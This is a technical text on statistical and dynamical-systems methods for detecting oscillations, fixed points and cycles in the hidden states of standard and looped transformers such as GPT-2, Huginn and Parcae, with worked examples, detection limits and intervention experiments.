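Even a clear difference from the surrogates would not establish a limit cycle, since chaos, changing variance, or a few very large values can also produce such a difference. To address the large values, Theiler and colleagues offer a variant whose surrogates contain exactly the same values as the data.

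Surrogates are also useful for checking the measurement itself. Theiler and colleagues sampled a chaotic equation very densely and estimated the dimension of its attractor, roughly the number of variables needed to describe the motion. The estimate levelled off at a low value, which would normally suggest a simple attractor, but it did the same for the surrogates. With more widely spaced samples, the data and the surrogates differed clearly. Their estimator of chaos also often gave positive results for surrogates, even though the surrogates' dynamics were linear and contracting, and they left it out of the study.

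### When the causal mask produces the result

Untrained networks can expose a similar fault in an analysis of transformers. *Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests a theory by Geshkovski and colleagues in which attention pulls the tokens' states into clusters that last for a while before merging. The post examines whether attention heads in GPT-2, ALBERT and BERT keep such clusters apart.

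For each head, the author rescaled the attention matrix until every row and column summed to 1, then treated it as a graph linking the tokens. A graph's Fiedler value is 0 if it falls into separate parts and larger if it is well connected. The author counted a head as routing tokens into clusters if its average Fiedler value was below 0.3, and every head in GPT-2 met this criterion on every prompt.

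GPT-2 has a causal mask, which prevents tokens from attending to later ones. The first token can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1. If rescaling the attention matrix must also make the first column sum to 1, no other token can attend to the first. The second token can then attend only to itself, and so on. The only matrix that meets these conditions is the identity, which links no token to any other. The rescaling therefore pushes every causal attention pattern towards a Fiedler value of 0, whatever the head has learned.

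An untrained GPT-2 Large gave values of about 0.000, the same as the trained models, and the author suspended the GPT-2 result. Untrained ALBERT, which has no causal mask, gave a value of about 0.97. The author attributes this contrast to the mask alone, although ALBERT also differs in other ways, such as applying one block repeatedly. Trained ALBERT had some heads with low values, so the separation in ALBERT appears to be learned.

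The paper also proposes subtracting the value that the mask gives when attention is uniform. This may not fix the measurement, because the rescaling pushes that baseline towards 0 as well. A measure that does not rescale the columns would be safer.

The controls also showed that clustering comes from the architecture and that training reduces it. In untrained GPT-2 Large, about 75% of token pairs reached a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with at most about 16% in the trained version. A follow-up post, *transformers resist their own architecture*, compares trained models with random weights of the same norm, so a difference in the overall size of the weights cannot explain the result. The random models collapsed almost at once, while the trained ones resisted collapse.

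According to the theory, the interaction energy, a measure of clustering, should rise at every layer, but it fell at some layer in every trained model. The LessWrong author interprets such falls as a sign of rotation. The energy also fell on most prompts in untrained GPT-2 Large, so a fall in GPT-2 is not evidence that the model learned to rotate its states.

Shuffling the input tokens instead of the weights preserves what the model has learned. If the analysis uses the last token, that token should stay in place. An oscillation that persists after the shuffle may still be real, but it does not depend on grammar.

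### The smallest oscillation that 32 layers can reveal

The periodogram I(k) of a single coordinate, or unit, is its power spectrum, defined earlier for token series, divided by the number of samples N.

Suppose a recording has N = 32 layers and 4,096 units. Without an oscillation, each unit's values are independent, normally distributed noise (white noise) with a known variance σ². There are 15 frequencies between 0 and half a cycle per layer. At each of them, I(k) follows an exponential distribution with mean σ², so

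P(I(k) > z·σ²) = exp(−z).

Searching 15 frequencies in each of 4,096 units requires 61,440 tests. Keeping the chance of any false positive at 5% requires exp(−z) = 0.05/61,440, which gives z = 14.0. A sinusoid of amplitude A at one of the 15 frequencies adds A²·32/4 = 8A² to the power, so it reaches the threshold of 14σ² when A = 1.32σ. Such an oscillation would account for 47% of the unit's variance.

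| Search | Tests | Power threshold | Smallest amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit, one period chosen in advance | 1 | 3.0σ² | 0.61σ |
| One unit, all 15 periods | 15 | 5.7σ² | 0.84σ |
| All units, one period chosen in advance | 4,096 | 11.3σ² | 1.19σ |
| All units, all 15 periods | 61,440 | 14.0σ² | 1.32σ |

The threshold depends on the logarithm of the number of tests, so running 61,440 tests only slightly more than doubles the smallest detectable amplitude compared with a single test. Series length has a much larger effect. With 1,024 tokens instead of 32 layers, the limit for all 4,096 units falls to 0.26σ, even with 511 frequencies to test per unit.

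The figure of 1.32σ is optimistic because, with noise, an oscillation of that amplitude exceeds the power threshold only about half the time. Detecting it 90% of the time takes about 1.6σ. A 12-layer period falls between two of the available frequencies, so even a 50% chance of detecting it takes roughly 1.6σ. If the variance must be estimated from the same 32 values, the oscillation inflates the estimate and raises the limit for a 50% chance to about 1.7σ.

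### Averaging prompts

If an oscillation has the same phase in every prompt and the noise is independent between prompts, averaging across M prompts preserves the amplitude and divides the noise variance by M. The detection limit becomes 1.32σ/√M, or 0.13σ for 100 prompts. If the phases differ, averaging the prompts' periodograms instead gives a limit of about 0.26σ for 100 prompts.

The assumption that noise is independent across prompts is doubtful, because all prompts pass through the same weights. Suppose 10% of the variance is an irregular pattern across the layers that is identical in every prompt. Averaging does not remove this pattern, so the detection limit cannot fall below 0.42σ, however many prompts are used. A researcher who averages 100 prompts and assumes a noise variance of σ²/100 would underestimate the variance by a factor of 10.9, and about 28% of all tests would exceed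 the threshold. Averaging more prompts would give stronger evidence that the pattern exists, but would not reveal whether it is periodic.

### Correlated units and coloured noise

Dividing 5% by the number of tests is still valid when units are correlated, although Theiler and colleagues note that such corrections tend to be too strict. If the 4,096 units moved in 100 independent groups, the threshold would fall to 10.3σ² and the smallest detectable amplitude to 1.14σ. Correlation has a larger effect on counts of significant units. If one unit passes by chance, the other 40 or so in its group are likely to pass too, with the same period.

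Surrogates can account for the correlation directly. An analyst can generate 1,000 surrogate recordings, using the same random signs or the same noise correlations for all units, and save the highest power in each recording across all units and frequencies. The threshold is the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed. This method also avoids estimating the extreme tail of a single test, which has a probability of about one in 1.2 million here.

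Noise whose power varies with frequency is called coloured. For the smooth noise described above, with total variance σ², the average power at period p is approximately

S(p) = σ²·(1 − φ²) / (1 + φ² − 2φ·cos(2π/p)),

and the smallest detectable amplitude is 1.32·√S(p). With φ = 0.8, it is about 3.0σ at a period of 32 layers, 2.0σ at 16, 1.1σ at 8 and 0.6σ at 4. (The formula is for long series, and with 32 values most of these limits are a few per cent higher.) Correlation between neighbouring layers thus hides slow oscillations and makes fast ones easier to find.

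Applying the white-noise threshold to such data would give many false positives at long periods. At a period of 32 layers, the average noise power is about 5σ², so about 6% of units, or roughly 250 of the 4,096, would exceed the 14σ² threshold even without any oscillation.

### Adding a known cycle

These limits assume idealised noise. A positive control measures the limit on real recordings by adding a cycle of known strength and period. For amplitude A and period p, replace each state with

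x′(l) = x(l) + A·(cos(2πl/p + θ)·u + sin(2πl/p + θ)·v),

where u and v are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. This should happen before any averaging, normalisation or trend removal, so that the test includes whatever those steps erase. The analysis passes if it reports the period p, or the nearest one available. Repeating the test with different amplitudes and periods gives the detection rate for each combination, and with A = 0 it should match the rate in the original recordings.

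The directions u and v matter because the residual stream has no privileged basis. If they are random directions in 4,096 dimensions, each unit receives only a small part of the cycle. Under the white-noise assumptions above, testing units separately would detect the cycle half the time only at A ≈ 12.5σ. Adding the power across all units before testing the 15 frequencies lowers this threshold to about 3.3σ. Separate tests are more sensitive to a cycle confined to one or two units, so it is worth injecting both spread-out and confined cycles.

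It also helps to test both a phase θ that is the same in every prompt and one that varies at random, because averaging across prompts erases a cycle with random phase, while subtracting the mean across prompts erases one with fixed phase. If the analysis misses a cycle of a given strength in the positive control, finding none in the original recordings does not rule out an oscillation of that strength.

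## Measuring cycles in looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same map on every pass, so its state can settle, cycle or drift in the strict sense of those words, which is impossible when every layer has its own weights. The loop also has no fixed length, so a researcher can run it for hundreds of passes and get a series long enough to tell a slow oscillation from a trend. However, a researcher can easily mistake the order of the blocks inside the loop for a cycle, or stop the run before the state has finished moving.

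### The parts of a looped model

In most looped language models, a few opening blocks turn the text into a set of vectors, e, and a few closing blocks turn the loop's last state into a prediction. With input injection, each pass through the repeated stack S computes

h(t+1) = S(h(t), e).

Huginn joins h(t) and e into a vector of twice the usual length, which a learned matrix maps back to 5,280 coordinates. Because h(0) is random noise, all the loop's information about the text comes from e.

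With injection, a loop can reach a final state that depends on the text but not on where the loop started. Without injection, the text enters only through the starting state, so a loop that settled at the same fixed point from every start would give the same answer to every text. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, the paper that introduced Huginn, compares looping with injection to gradient descent, which starts from a random guess and uses the data at every step to correct it.

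Blayney and colleagues ran four looped models for 128 passes on 256 school mathematics problems.

| Model | Opening, looped and closing blocks | Input injection | Passes in training | State over 128 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | Yes | 32 on average | Settles |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | Yes | 32 | Settles |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | Yes | 8 | Settles |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | No | 4 | Drifts |

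Retrofitted Llama is a Llama 3.2 model converted to a looped model after its original training. The test is harder for some models than for others, because 128 passes is four times the average Huginn used in training but 32 times the number Ouro used.

### Running the loop past its trained length

A search for cycles takes six steps:

1. Choose a text and a starting state, and run the loop for several times as many passes as in training.
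2. Save every token's state after every block of every pass.
3. For one block at a time, plot the distance from each state to that block's state on the last pass, and the length of the step from each pass to the next.
4. Over the later passes, compute the return measure R introduced earlier for p = 1, 2, 3 and so on.
5. Assign each token to one of the endings in the table below.
6. Compute the Jacobian of a whole pass at the ending, and check that its eigenvalues fit.

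| Ending | Distance to the last state | Step length | Return after p passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | Reaches zero long before the last pass | Falls to zero | Nothing left to measure except rounding errors |
| Cycle | Drops close to zero once per turn | Stays above zero | R is near 0 at the period and its multiples |
| Drift | Keeps falling until the last pass | Stays above zero or shrinks very slowly | R stays near 1 or above |
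| Unresolved | Changes character during the run | Still changing | Depends on which passes are included |

Both the distance and the step length need to be measured, because steps can keep shrinking without the state settling. For example, steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on in the same direction eventually carry the state past any given distance. Blayney and colleagues found that the change between passes in Ouro kept falling to a low level, but the model never reached a fixed point.

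Any threshold on step length will also count a slow enough orbit as settled. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a token in Huginn as settled once its state changes by less than 2% per pass for the rest of the run. A state that circles once every 42 passes moves only 0.15 times the circle's radius per pass, so it would count as settled if the radius were up to 13% of the state's length.

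Averages can also hide orbits. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) measured the relative change per pass in Huginn and four Parcae models on 1,000 sequences. The average change fell over successive passes in all five models, most slowly in the largest Parcae model, and the paper concludes that the models contract to fixed points. But if one token in 5,000 kept orbiting with a 15% change per pass, it would add only 0.003 percentage points to that average.

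Those runs used bfloat16, a number format with two or three significant digits. Its values just above 1 are 0.0078 apart, so if the state is stored in this format, adding 0.003 to a coordinate of 1 would leave it unchanged, and a slow drift could stop. Rounding can also make the last digit of a settled state flip back and forth forever. Repeating the suspicious runs in higher precision exposes both errors.

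Each token also needs to be classified separately. Tokens in Huginn settle after different numbers of passes, and *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* found a correlation of only 0.14 between the number of passes and position in the text. But attention brings the states of earlier tokens into each token's update, so one circling token can make later ones circle with the same period. It therefore makes sense to start with the earliest token that fails to settle, since every token before it has stopped moving.

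### Orbits and sliders in Huginn

Huginn's developers trained it to make good predictions after a randomly chosen number of passes, without requiring its state to end up in any particular way. For a few prompts, they then measured how far each token's state was from its state after 128 passes. In an unsafe question, this distance shrank quickly for most tokens but much more slowly for those in the key part of the question. For the token "school", it rose and fell along the way.

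They fitted one PCA to all the tokens of a sequence and plotted the paths of single tokens on the first six components, in three pairs. Many tokens converged. The "3" in a math problem about a 3-egg omelette quickly fell into an orbit visible in all three pairs. They often saw orbits on words such as "makes" and "thinks", which shape the structure of the response. The token "wrong" in the unsafe question moved steadily in one direction. They call this a slider and suggest that the model could use it to count passes.

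Loops on a PCA plot are weak evidence of a cycle because random walks can produce them too. Stronger evidence is that the same orbits, fixed points and drifts appeared when the developers restarted the loop from different random states. Independent random walks would not repeat like this, and in a purely linear rotation the size of the circle would depend on the starting state. But a slowly damped spiral could give the same result. If its radius shrinks by 1% per pass, 28% of it is left after 128 passes. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) treats it as an open question whether an orbit supports the computation or is a slowly decaying mode that only delays settling.

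### A still point that looks like a closed path

Blayney and colleagues' proof that every layer settles when the whole stack does takes only a few lines. Write the stack as

S(X) = B_k(…B_2(B_1(X))…)

and suppose that S(X) = X. Applying the first block to both sides gives

B_1(B_k(…B_2(B_1(X))…)) = B_1(X).

If Y stands for B_1(X), the state after the first block, this becomes

B_1(B_k(…B_2(Y)…)) = Y.

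So Y is a fixed point of the same loop entered one block later. Repeating the step gives a fixed point after every block. Input injection does not change the argument because e is constant. The proof also works for cycles, so if the state before the first block repeats every p passes, the state after every block does too.

A loop of two blocks acting on a single number shows how the measured behavior depends on which states are recorded. The first block computes x/2 + 3 and the second subtracts 2, so a whole pass computes x/2 + 1. Starting from 10, the loop produces the following states.

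| Pass | After block 1 | After block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Limit | 4 | 2 |

Recording every block gives a series that ends in 4, 2, 4, 2, and a Fourier transform would show a strong peak at a period of two blocks. Recording once per pass gives a series that settles at 4 or 2, depending on which block is recorded. The derivative of the whole pass is 0.5, so deviations from the settled value decay steadily without oscillating.

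Blayney and colleagues plotted Retrofitted Llama's states after every block and found that successive passes traced the same closed path. The four-block cycle in Huginn's token ranks, described earlier, also arises from running the blocks in the same order on each pass. The parity model's four-state cycle involved only one block, recorded once per pass, so the order of the blocks cannot explain it.

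A true orbit in a multi-block loop combines motion from block to block within each pass with motion from pass to pass. Blayney and colleagues recorded all four blocks of Huginn on a prompt that produced orbits, and found orbits after the intermediate blocks too. If such an orbit takes 10 passes, the full recording has a fast pattern that repeats every 4 blocks and a slow one that repeats every 40.

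### How often the state keeps moving

The orbits that Huginn's developers showed were selected examples. To estimate how common they are, Blayney and colleagues classified every token in the test questions of GSM8K. They took the state after the last looped block on each pass and computed its cosine similarity to the state after pass 128. Their algorithm then applies the following rules in order:

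1. If at least 90% of the similarities are 0.95 or higher, the ending is a fixed point.
2. Otherwise, subtract a straight line and find the strongest frequency. If it completes at least two cycles and swings by at least 0.05 from top to bottom, the ending is an orbit.
3. Otherwise, if the fitted line rises by more than 0.05 over the series, the ending is a slider.
4. Anything else is unknown.

The results for Huginn depended on the system prompt, the instructions placed before the question.

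| System prompt | Tokens that do not settle | Tokens in orbit | Questions with at least one unsettled token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.76% |
| One sentence about mathematics | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| Long description of a thoughtful assistant | 0.14% | 0.13% | 2.81% |
| Padding tokens of the same length | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.83% |

Huginn's developers had used the long description when plotting orbits, which partly explains why orbits looked more common in their plots. The description's length does not account for the whole effect, because padding produced far fewer orbits. In Retrofitted Llama, only 0.08% of the questions contained an unsettled token without a system prompt, and none did in the other prompt conditions.

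Blayney and colleagues warn that the exact percentages vary a lot with the thresholds, which they chose by looking at the trajectories. The rules can misclassify tokens in both directions. If a state consists of a constant part of length 1 and a part that circles with radius a, its similarity to the last state never falls below (1 − a²)/(1 + a²), so any orbit with a radius of up to 0.16 counts as a fixed point. Conversely, a token whose similarity after t passes is 1 − 0.5·exp(−t/10) does settle, but it takes 23 passes to reach 0.95, which is too slow for the first rule. Its strongest frequency completes only one cycle, and the fitted line rises by about 0.2, so the algorithm would classify it as a slider.

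On the same token, their algorithm often reported an orbit after one block and a fixed point after another, which also suggests that the thresholds affect the results. By the argument in their proof, the state cannot orbit after one block and stay fixed after another in exact arithmetic once the earlier tokens have settled. The same orbit is probably above the threshold after one block, where it is large compared with the rest of the state, and below the threshold after another.

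Comparing the late states with two references, such as passes 128 and 256, would correct many of the false sliders, because a settled state is the same at both passes. To detect the missed orbits, one can subtract each token's mean state over the late passes, which removes the constant part, before computing the similarities.

### Why input injection helps a loop settle

To separate the effects of architecture from those of training, Blayney and colleagues used the untrained 12-layer loops mentioned earlier. None of the normalisation layouts produced a stable fixed point without input injection. Most did when input injection was added, but Ouro's layout remained unstable.

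Part of the explanation is in the linear part of the update,

h(t+1) = A·h(t) + B·e + N(h(t), e),

where N stands for everything nonlinear. If the loop only normalises the inputs of its sublayers and has no injection, the residual connection copies the whole state, so A is the identity matrix. Its spectral radius, the largest magnitude of any eigenvalue, is exactly 1, and the linear part never forgets anything. With injection, A is half of the learned matrix that combines h and e. If its entries start as independent random numbers with standard deviation σ, its spectral radius in D dimensions is close to σ√D for large D. A common way of setting the initial weights, Xavier initialisation, makes this about 0.82.

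The spectral radius is 0.48 in trained Retrofitted Llama, so training kept it below 1. It is 0.24 in Huginn, but the linear analysis does not strictly hold there because Huginn normalises the stream itself.

They then changed the linear part directly in small Parcae models, replacing A with a single number. With 1.0, the state kept growing, and predictions got worse beyond the 16 passes used in training. With 0.25, the state and the predictions both stayed stable. This is good evidence that the linear part matters, since little else differed between the models.

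### A stable linear part can still leave an orbit

A spectral radius below 1 would guarantee settling if the update had no nonlinear part. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, examined what it guarantees with one. The models are small variants of Parcae in which each pass keeps a fraction ρ of the previous state, called the carry, and adds the block's output f:

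h(t+1) = ρ·h(t) + f(h(t), e).

Every path through the block includes a normalisation, so the length of f cannot exceed some constant C. Each pass therefore gives

‖h(t+1)‖ ≤ ρ·‖h(t)‖ + C,

and in the long run the state's length cannot exceed C/(1 − ρ). A theorem by Brouwer then implies that there is at least one fixed point within this range. But nothing in the argument requires the state to reach it, because the fixed point may repel nearby states.

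One coordinate is enough for an example. Take

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) − 3·tanh(x(t)),

where tanh always lies between −1 and 1. The carry is only 0.5, and x = 0 is a fixed point. The derivative there is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, however, so a small displacement changes sign and grows 2.5 times on each pass. Starting from 0.1, the values are −0.25, 0.61, −1.32, 1.94 and −1.91, after which they alternate between about 1.915 and −1.915. Nearby starts reach the same two values, so this is an attracting cycle with period 2, even though the linear part alone would shrink to zero.

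In loops with random weights, Buehlmaier found states that did not settle. The results below were measured after 20,000 passes, with ρ = 0.9 and 100 random initialisations for each width.

| Width | Settled | Still settling | Not settling | Average passes to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 75 | 8 | 17 | 1,200 |
| 64 | 76 | 4 | 20 | 1,700 |
| 128 | 73 | 8 | 19 | 3,300 |
| 256 | 61 | 10 | 29 | 4,800 |

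An orbit in a trained model may therefore not have been learned, so the same loop with random weights is a useful control. Blayney and colleagues also saw some untrained loops oscillate when they increased the number of layers to 16, despite input injection. Buehlmaier's label for these cases means only that the change per pass stopped falling. The motion may or may not be periodic, and Buehlmaier notes that some of these loops might settle eventually.

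The state a loop settles into may also have little to do with how the model produces its answer. Buehlmaier trained one model to copy a symbol across six positions in exactly eight passes. Its accuracy was 100% after 8 passes, 89% after 9, 42% after 10, and at chance from 12 on. The output layer could decode the answer from states on the way to the fixed point, but not from the fixed point itself. Studies that use long runs should therefore separately analyze the passes the model uses in practice.

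### The Jacobian of a whole pass

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a pass is the product of the Jacobians of its blocks, with the last block on the left. A looped model repeats this pass, whereas an ordinary model runs its layers only once, so the eigenvalues of the looped model's Jacobian predict its behavior near a fixed point, just as eigenvalues did for the two-dimensional rotation introduced earlier. For a cycle of p passes, the relevant matrix is the product of the Jacobians along all p passes.

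The state has to be very close to the fixed point before the spectral radius can show whether the loop is stable. Buehlmaier required the relative change per pass to be below one billionth. In the copying model, the spectral radius was about 0.72 at the settled state for each of two inputs. After eight passes, when the model gives its answer, it was 1.24 for one input and 1.66 for the other. Taken alone, those two values would suggest that the loop is unstable.

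A small disturbance at a fixed point can grow before it decays, because the matrix may be far from normal. At ρ = 0.3, the settled loops had an average largest singular value of 1.88 and an average spectral radius of 0.84. If the run after a disturbance is short, the loop could therefore appear to be leaving the fixed point.

With a causal mask, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian for all tokens depend only on each token's effect on itself, as in an ordinary model. The full Jacobian can be enormous, but finding its eigenvalues takes only one smaller matrix per token, with 5,280 rows in Huginn. Some of these eigenvalues may come from the architecture alone. LayerNorm, a common normalisation step, ignores any constant added to all coordinates of a token, so in Buehlmaier's loops with a single carry, such a shift decays by a factor of exactly ρ per pass. This makes ρ an eigenvalue whatever the model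 has learned.

### Fifteen networks with the same accuracy

*Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (Kim, 2026) used these eigenvalues to show that networks with identical performance can have different dynamics. Fifteen networks, each with 16 coordinates, learned to classify a signal as positive or negative. On some trials the signal disappeared partway through, so the network had to hold its answer. The networks differed in their random starting weights and in how often the signal disappeared. All fifteen reached 1.000 accuracy, and the linear part of each had a spectral radius of 0.90.

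A typical network had one fixed point for each decision. Kim strengthened the evidence for one decision and tracked the fixed point for the other. The table gives the main outcomes, with counts from a separate set of ten networks that differed only in their random start.

| Outcome | What happens as the evidence gets stronger | Networks out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold | A real eigenvalue reaches 1, and the fixed point merges with an unstable one and disappears | 5 |
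| Neimark–Sacker | A complex pair reaches magnitude 1, and the fixed point remains but becomes unstable | 1 |
| Rigid | The fixed point stays stable over the whole range tested | 1 |
| Monostable | There is only one stable decision to begin with | 3 |

In the Neimark–Sacker network, the eigenvalue pair at the crossing was 0.9886 ± 0.1504i. Its magnitude is √(0.9886² + 0.1504²) = 0.99998, or 1 within rounding. Its angle is arctan(0.1504/0.9886) = 0.151 radians, about 8.7 degrees, so a full turn takes 2π/0.151 ≈ 42 passes.

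Whether a small displacement shrinks or grows depends on the magnitude. At 0.99, it shrinks by about a third with each turn, and the state spirals in to the fixed point. At 1.01, it grows by about half with each turn, until the state is far enough out for the nonlinear part of the map to change the growth. If the nonlinear part slows the growth, the state ends up circling at a distance where growth and decay balance. This is a limit cycle in the loose sense, because the state may never land on exactly the same point twice. If it speeds up the growth, no such orbit surrounds the unstable fixed point, and the state leaves the area.

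Kim observed the first kind of behaviour over a narrow range of evidence strengths, from 0.0386, where the pair crossed, up to 0.0497. In this range, states that started near the fixed point kept moving without settling or escaping for as long as Kim followed them, up to 250,000 passes. With stronger evidence they escaped. The motion was around the decision that the evidence contradicts, so it doesn't suggest that the network reaches the right answer by circling.

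The fold networks show that a run can be misleading even when there is no cycle. Just past the fold, where the fixed point has disappeared, the state still slows down near the fixed point's former location. The time it takes to get through is proportional to 1/√ε, where ε is the distance past the fold. If the constants in the map equal 1, this takes (π/2)/√ε passes, or 157 for ε = 0.0001. A run of 128 passes would end too early and record a fixed point, or a slider, that does not exist. Such cases are more common than a normal distribution would suggest. On problems of evenly spread difficulty, Kim found that the share still unresolved after N passes fell only as 1/N², so ten times as many passes left about 1% as many problems unresolved.

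The Jacobian at a single input would not have distinguished fold networks from Neimark–Sacker networks. Kim measured how much rotation it contained at the resting state, and the values for the two groups overlapped. In some networks, a complex pair of eigenvalues later met on the real line and ended in a fold. Kim could identify the outcome only by changing the input gradually and following the eigenvalues. A language model has no single input that controls the amount of evidence, but one can vary its injected vectors. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, continuously varied the input embeddings of small looped Sudoku solvers and verified with computer-assisted proofs that this can remove an attracting fixed point that gives a wrong answer.

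## Testing whether an oscillation affects the computation

A cycle in a looped model can be real and still have nothing to do with the answer. Kim's fifteen networks, for example, reached the same accuracy with different dynamics. An oscillation may hold information that the model needs, it may only delay settling, or it may do neither, and recordings alone can't tell these cases apart. The researcher has to change the oscillation and see what follows:

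1. Split the state into the part that oscillates and a remainder.
2. Multiply the oscillating part by a factor α, such as 0.5 or 0, and leave the remainder alone.
3. Let the unmodified model continue from the new state.
4. Compare the later states, the settling time and the answer with those of the original run.
5. Repeat with a change of the same length in a direction that does not oscillate.

The last step is necessary because any large enough change can disrupt a model. Making the change only once also matters, because holding the oscillating part at zero on every pass would replace the model's map with a different one, and we may learn little about the original from its behaviour.

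### Isolating a mode near a solution

*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (Park and Rusch) applies the first four steps to two small looped models that solve puzzles such as Sudoku. The Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), introduced in *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović et al., 2026), repeats two transformer layers until the state stops changing. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) alternates between a fast and a slow module.

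For each puzzle, they used a numerical solver to find a fixed point z\* that decodes to the correct solution, then computed J, the Jacobian of one step at z\*. Near z\*, the displacement δ = z − z\* follows δ(t+1) ≈ J·δ(t). They selected the eigenvalue of J with the largest magnitude, which belongs to the slowest-decaying mode, and kept the puzzles where it was a negative real number or part of a complex pair.

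To measure this mode, they used left eigenvectors, meaning eigenvectors of Jᵀ. If the columns of U are at right angles, have length 1 and span the left eigenvectors of the mode, then u = Uᵀ·δ is its coordinate and e = δ − U·u is the remainder. These follow

u(t+1) = S·u(t)

e(t+1) = A·e(t) + B·u(t),

where S, A and B are blocks of J. The oscillation drives the remainder through B, but the remainder does not act back on u. Once u is zero it therefore stays zero, at least while the linear approximation holds. A coordinate based on ordinary eigenvectors at right angles would not generally have this property, because J is rarely normal.

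They took a state from an ordinary run after it had come close to z\* and replaced it with

z = z\* + e + α·U·u, with α = 1, 0.5 or 0.

The original model then continued from each of the three states.

### How a slow mode delays everything else

A system with one oscillating coordinate and one other coordinate shows what to expect:

u(t+1) = −0.95·u(t)

e(t+1) = 0.7·e(t) + 1.65·u(t).

By itself, u takes about 90 steps to fall to 1% of its starting size, since ln(100)/−ln(0.95) = 89.8. A coordinate that shrinks by a factor of 0.7 per step takes about 13. But u keeps pushing e, so e cannot settle much before u does. If both start at 1 and we multiply u by α at the start, the solution is

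e(t) = (1 + α)·0.7^t − α·(−0.95)^t.

| Change at the start | Steps until e stays below 0.01 |
|---|---|
| None (α = 1) | 90 |
| Halve the oscillation (α = 0.5) | 77 |
| Remove the oscillation (α = 0) | 13 |
| Keep the oscillation and set e to zero | 90 |

Halving the oscillation saves only 13 steps because the rate of decay stays the same. The control of equal size in the last row saves no steps. Weak coupling also delays settling. With a coupling of 0.165 instead of 1.65, the unchanged system still needs 45 steps to settle.

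Park and Rusch prove the general result for an oscillating mode that shrinks by a factor r per step and is coupled to a remainder that would shrink faster on its own. The remainder takes ln(1/d)/−ln(r) steps, plus a bounded correction, to settle within a small distance d. If r is exactly 1, it never settles. The leading term depends on r but not on the angle of rotation, so the delay comes from slow decay, and a slow mode that did not oscillate could also cause it.

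### Predicted and measured settling times

The Jacobian and the state at the moment of intervention are enough to predict the outcome, without fitting anything to the later run. After k steps, the remainder should differ from its value in the α = 0 run by α·(I − UUᵀ)·Jᵏ·U·u. In both models, the measured differences were close to this prediction. The number of steps saved by removing the oscillation was also close to its predicted value, and the decoded answer in FPRM stayed the same.

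The two oscillations had very different shapes. The table gives medians, with settling times in layer executions so that the models are comparable.

| | FPRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation per step | 179.7° | 3.9° |
| Gap between r and the decay factor of the rest | 0.0176 | 0.035 |
| Settling time | 218 | 768 |
| Settling time without the leading mode's contribution | 162 | 672 |

In FPRM, the mode changes sign at nearly every step. With two layer executions per step, the median run takes 109 steps to settle, enough for more than 50 full cycles. HRM's mode is a slow spiral that would take about 92 steps to complete one turn. The median run settles in 32 steps, well before a full turn, but the mode still delays the rest of the state.

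Removing the oscillation would shorten settling time by about 26% and 13%, far less than in the worked example, because the rest of the state decays nearly as slowly as the leading mode. With r = 0.95 and a gap of 0.0176, settling time would fall from 90 steps to 66.

This is good evidence for the mechanism, since a prediction with no fitted quantities matched two models with different dynamics. It doesn't show how often oscillations are the bottleneck, because Park and Rusch selected puzzles in which the slowest mode oscillated. The unchanged answer is unsurprising, because the intervention takes place near a fixed point that already encodes the solution, and both runs approach that point.

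### Suppressing the oscillation earlier

Park and Rusch separately tested whether FPRM needs the oscillation to find the solution, using a different intervention. They estimated a direction of alternation from the preceding updates, then halved the component of each later update along that direction. An early version of the intervention began before the decoded answer had stopped changing, and a late version began afterwards. As a control, they removed the same amount of update energy along a direction that did not alternate.

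| Intervention | Change in final accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early suppression of the oscillation | −5.9 | −13.1 to −0.6 |
| Early control | −1.1 | −2.8 to 0.0 |
| Late suppression of the oscillation | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 |

With early suppression, the answer also took longer to stop changing. Park and Rusch conclude that alternating motion can be part of the reasoning even though it slows the final approach.

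The evidence that the early alternation affects accuracy is weaker than the evidence for the delay. The interval for early suppression nearly reaches zero and overlaps the control's, so a direct test of the difference would be more convincing. Halving every update along a direction also slows any steady progress in that direction, so the lost accuracy may not come from suppressing the alternation. Far from a fixed point, no single Jacobian governs every step, so the early alternation may not be the same mode as the late one.

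### Damping

Damping reduces oscillation by moving the state only part of the way to its next value. If f is one step of the model, the damped step is

g(z) = η·f(z) + (1 − η)·z,

with η between 0 and 1. The fixed points stay the same, because g(z) = z exactly when f(z) = z. Each eigenvalue λ of the Jacobian becomes 1 + η·(λ − 1), which lies on the straight line between λ and 1. Movahedi and colleagues prove that a small enough η makes a fixed point attract nearby states if every eigenvalue has a real part below 1. The condition for each eigenvalue is

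η < 2·(1 − Re λ)/|λ − 1|².

The one-coordinate loop from the previous section alternates between about 1.915 and −1.915. Its derivative at zero is −2.5, so η must be below 0.57 for damping to make zero stable. With η = 0.5, the damped step has a derivative of −0.75 at zero, so zero attracts nearby states. From either point of the cycle, one damped step averages 1.915 and −1.915 and reaches zero.

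The same setting can slow down other modes. *Stabilizing Vector Approximate Message Passing with Circuit-Designed Lag-Lead Damping* (2026) makes this point about single-factor damping in a signal-processing algorithm. The table shows the effect of η = 0.5 on three modes.

| Mode | Steps to fall to 1%, undamped | Steps to fall to 1%, damped |
|---|---|---|
| Flip, λ = −0.95 | 90 | 2 |
| Spiral, magnitude 0.95, 3.9° per step | 90 | 178 |
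| Steady decay, λ = 0.7 | 13 | 29 |

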